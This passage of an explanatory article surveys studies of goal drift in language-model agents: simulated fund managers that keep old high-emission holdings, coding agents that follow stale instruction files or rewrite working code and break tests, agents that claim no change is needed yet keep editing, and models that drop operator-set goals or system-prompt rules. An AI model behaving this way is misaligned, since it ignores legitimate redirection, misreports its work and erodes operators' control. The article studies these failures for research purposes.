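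The strongest models failed only when the updates became very complicated. Given logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the final state. Tracking a long chain of changes is much harder than noticing that a user has asked for something else, and Guo and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors occur in deployed agents.

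### Selling what the old goal bought

An agent that changes its plan often has to undo work as well as do something new. The login agent, for example, has to revert the two files it has edited.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated investment fund. They told the agent to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then to minimise carbon emissions and sell its high-emission shares. They measured separately whether the agent bought the wrong shares after the switch and whether it failed to sell the high-emission ones it already held.

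Failing to sell was the bigger problem. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch. But it kept far too many of its old shares in the hardest version, where it had pursued profits for 64 rounds and then received emails and news articles urging it to continue. Its portfolio share in high-emission companies ended up 72 percentage points higher than that of an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start.

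To find the cause, Arike and colleagues emptied the agent's context at the switch but left its portfolio alone. Failures then stopped increasing with the length of the profit-seeking phase, which suggests that the old text in the context was the cause. But emptying the context also removes the evidence that the agent chose the shares, so the agent may still have been favoring its own choices. Another test makes that less likely. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless strings, the models still did worse as the number of strings grew. Continuing a pattern could explain this, whereas attachment to meaningless strings hardly could. Models that had drifted more in the original experiment also tended to do worse in this test, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

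Those models date from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer ones, this time switching the goal from low emissions to profits. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund until some time after the switch, and then another model took over. After a long first phase, most of the newer models correctly named profit as the goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently moved the whole portfolio into profitable shares within ten rounds.

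The instructions may be part of the cause. In a related test, GPT-5-mini reliably moved the whole portfolio only when its instructions said that the budget included shares it already held. A model might reasonably read "maximise profits" as applying only to new investments. Similarly, a developer who tells the login agent to switch fixes should also tell it to revert the two files.

The closest test to an actual redirection is Menon and colleagues' goal reversal experiment. After a model had pursued profits for 15 rounds, the researchers changed the goal in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of its context, to low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B consistently failed to switch, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless it was allowed to reason first.

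But no message told the models that their goal had changed. The new goal appeared only at the top of a long record of profit-seeking. Some models may not have noticed the edit, and others may have noticed it but continued seeking profit anyway. A message announcing the new goal would help distinguish these cases. The setting matters too. When the researchers had models rank patients in a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from an agent that had drifted.

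### Instructions that nobody withdrew

Sometimes an agent keeps to an old course because its instructions still require it. Many projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, which can go out of date as the code changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file and the code disagreed. For example, the file might specify Python's print command for messages where all the existing code used a logging library. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature.

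About 90% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instructions giving existing code precedence when it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%, Codex CLI stopped rewriting old code, and every run passed its tests.

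None of the four causes in the table fits this result well. The agents had read the file but hadn't written it, and the old text was still in their context when the extra sentence changed their behaviour. Xu and Wu attribute the result to the file's authority. The agent's software presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control. The outdated line continues to outrank the code until somebody withdraws it or says what takes priority over it.

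So the agents seemed stubborn because they were following instructions, and one sentence was enough to redirect them. But that sentence could hold a project back if a team changes the file first to move the code to a new convention, because the agent would keep following the existing code. Xu and Wu tested only cases in which the file was outdated.

### Giving way too easily

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, found that agents were easy to push into pointless changes. This suggests that agents are not generally hard to redirect. A simulated developer asked agents ten times in a row to refactor a program, which means tidying the code without changing what it does. The researchers chose code that was already clean, and most of the measured improvement came in the first round.

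The agents made changes in all but 454 of 3,000 turns. On the smaller programs, Claude Opus 4.8 declined soonest, on about the third turn on average. One agent wrote, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated." But refusals often didn't last. After its first turn without an edit, Opus changed lines amounting to 6.7 times the length of the original program, more than any other model.

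Jiang and colleagues also report that on the larger programs, Opus edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. This figure is less reliable because it depends on a search for key phrases, which might not distinguish an agent that calls the code finished and edits it anyway from one that edits it and then calls it finished. Across the study, the search flagged about 600 turns, and the agent had edited the code in about 170. The researchers count those 170 as false alarms when they report the search's accuracy, but as contradictions when they measure the agents' consistency.

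The simulated developer never told the agents to stop, so they weren't disobeying by continuing to edit. Like Self-Refine, the agents accepted each new draft. They also showed little tendency to preserve their own work. In each of the smaller programs, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 classes, methods or similar elements that it had added itself. A keep-or-discard loop with a good measure of code quality would have rejected many of these edits.

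Models can also drop the goal itself when a user asks for a different one. Menon and colleagues asked models to pursue profits in the system prompt, then asked for low emissions in the user message that immediately followed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept the system prompt's goal in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually adopted the user's. Switching was right if the user was entitled to set the goal, but the models were too compliant if a company had set it and users weren't allowed to change it.

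Pressure to change course can also come from outside the user's instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke the rules in their system prompts when something in their surroundings appealed to a value such as security. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma overreacted to worthless advice, which is another case of a model changing course too easily.

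In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning ignored a new goal in its system prompt after 15 rounds of pursuing the old one. In another, it had no such history and adopted a new goal from a user. The tests differ in several respects, including who gave the instruction, where it appeared and how much old behaviour came between the instruction and the next action, so they don't show which difference matters most.

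Still, agents fail to change course under fairly consistent conditions. They tend to comply when a user asks directly for something new, even if the request is pointless or conflicts with higher-priority instructions. They tend to keep to their current plan when nobody announces the change, when their context is full of examples of the old behaviour, or when the new goal requires undoing earlier work that the instruction doesn't mention. For the login repair, "Renew the session at every click, and revert the two files you changed" should work better than "make the login better" because it is direct, recent and explicit about what to undo.
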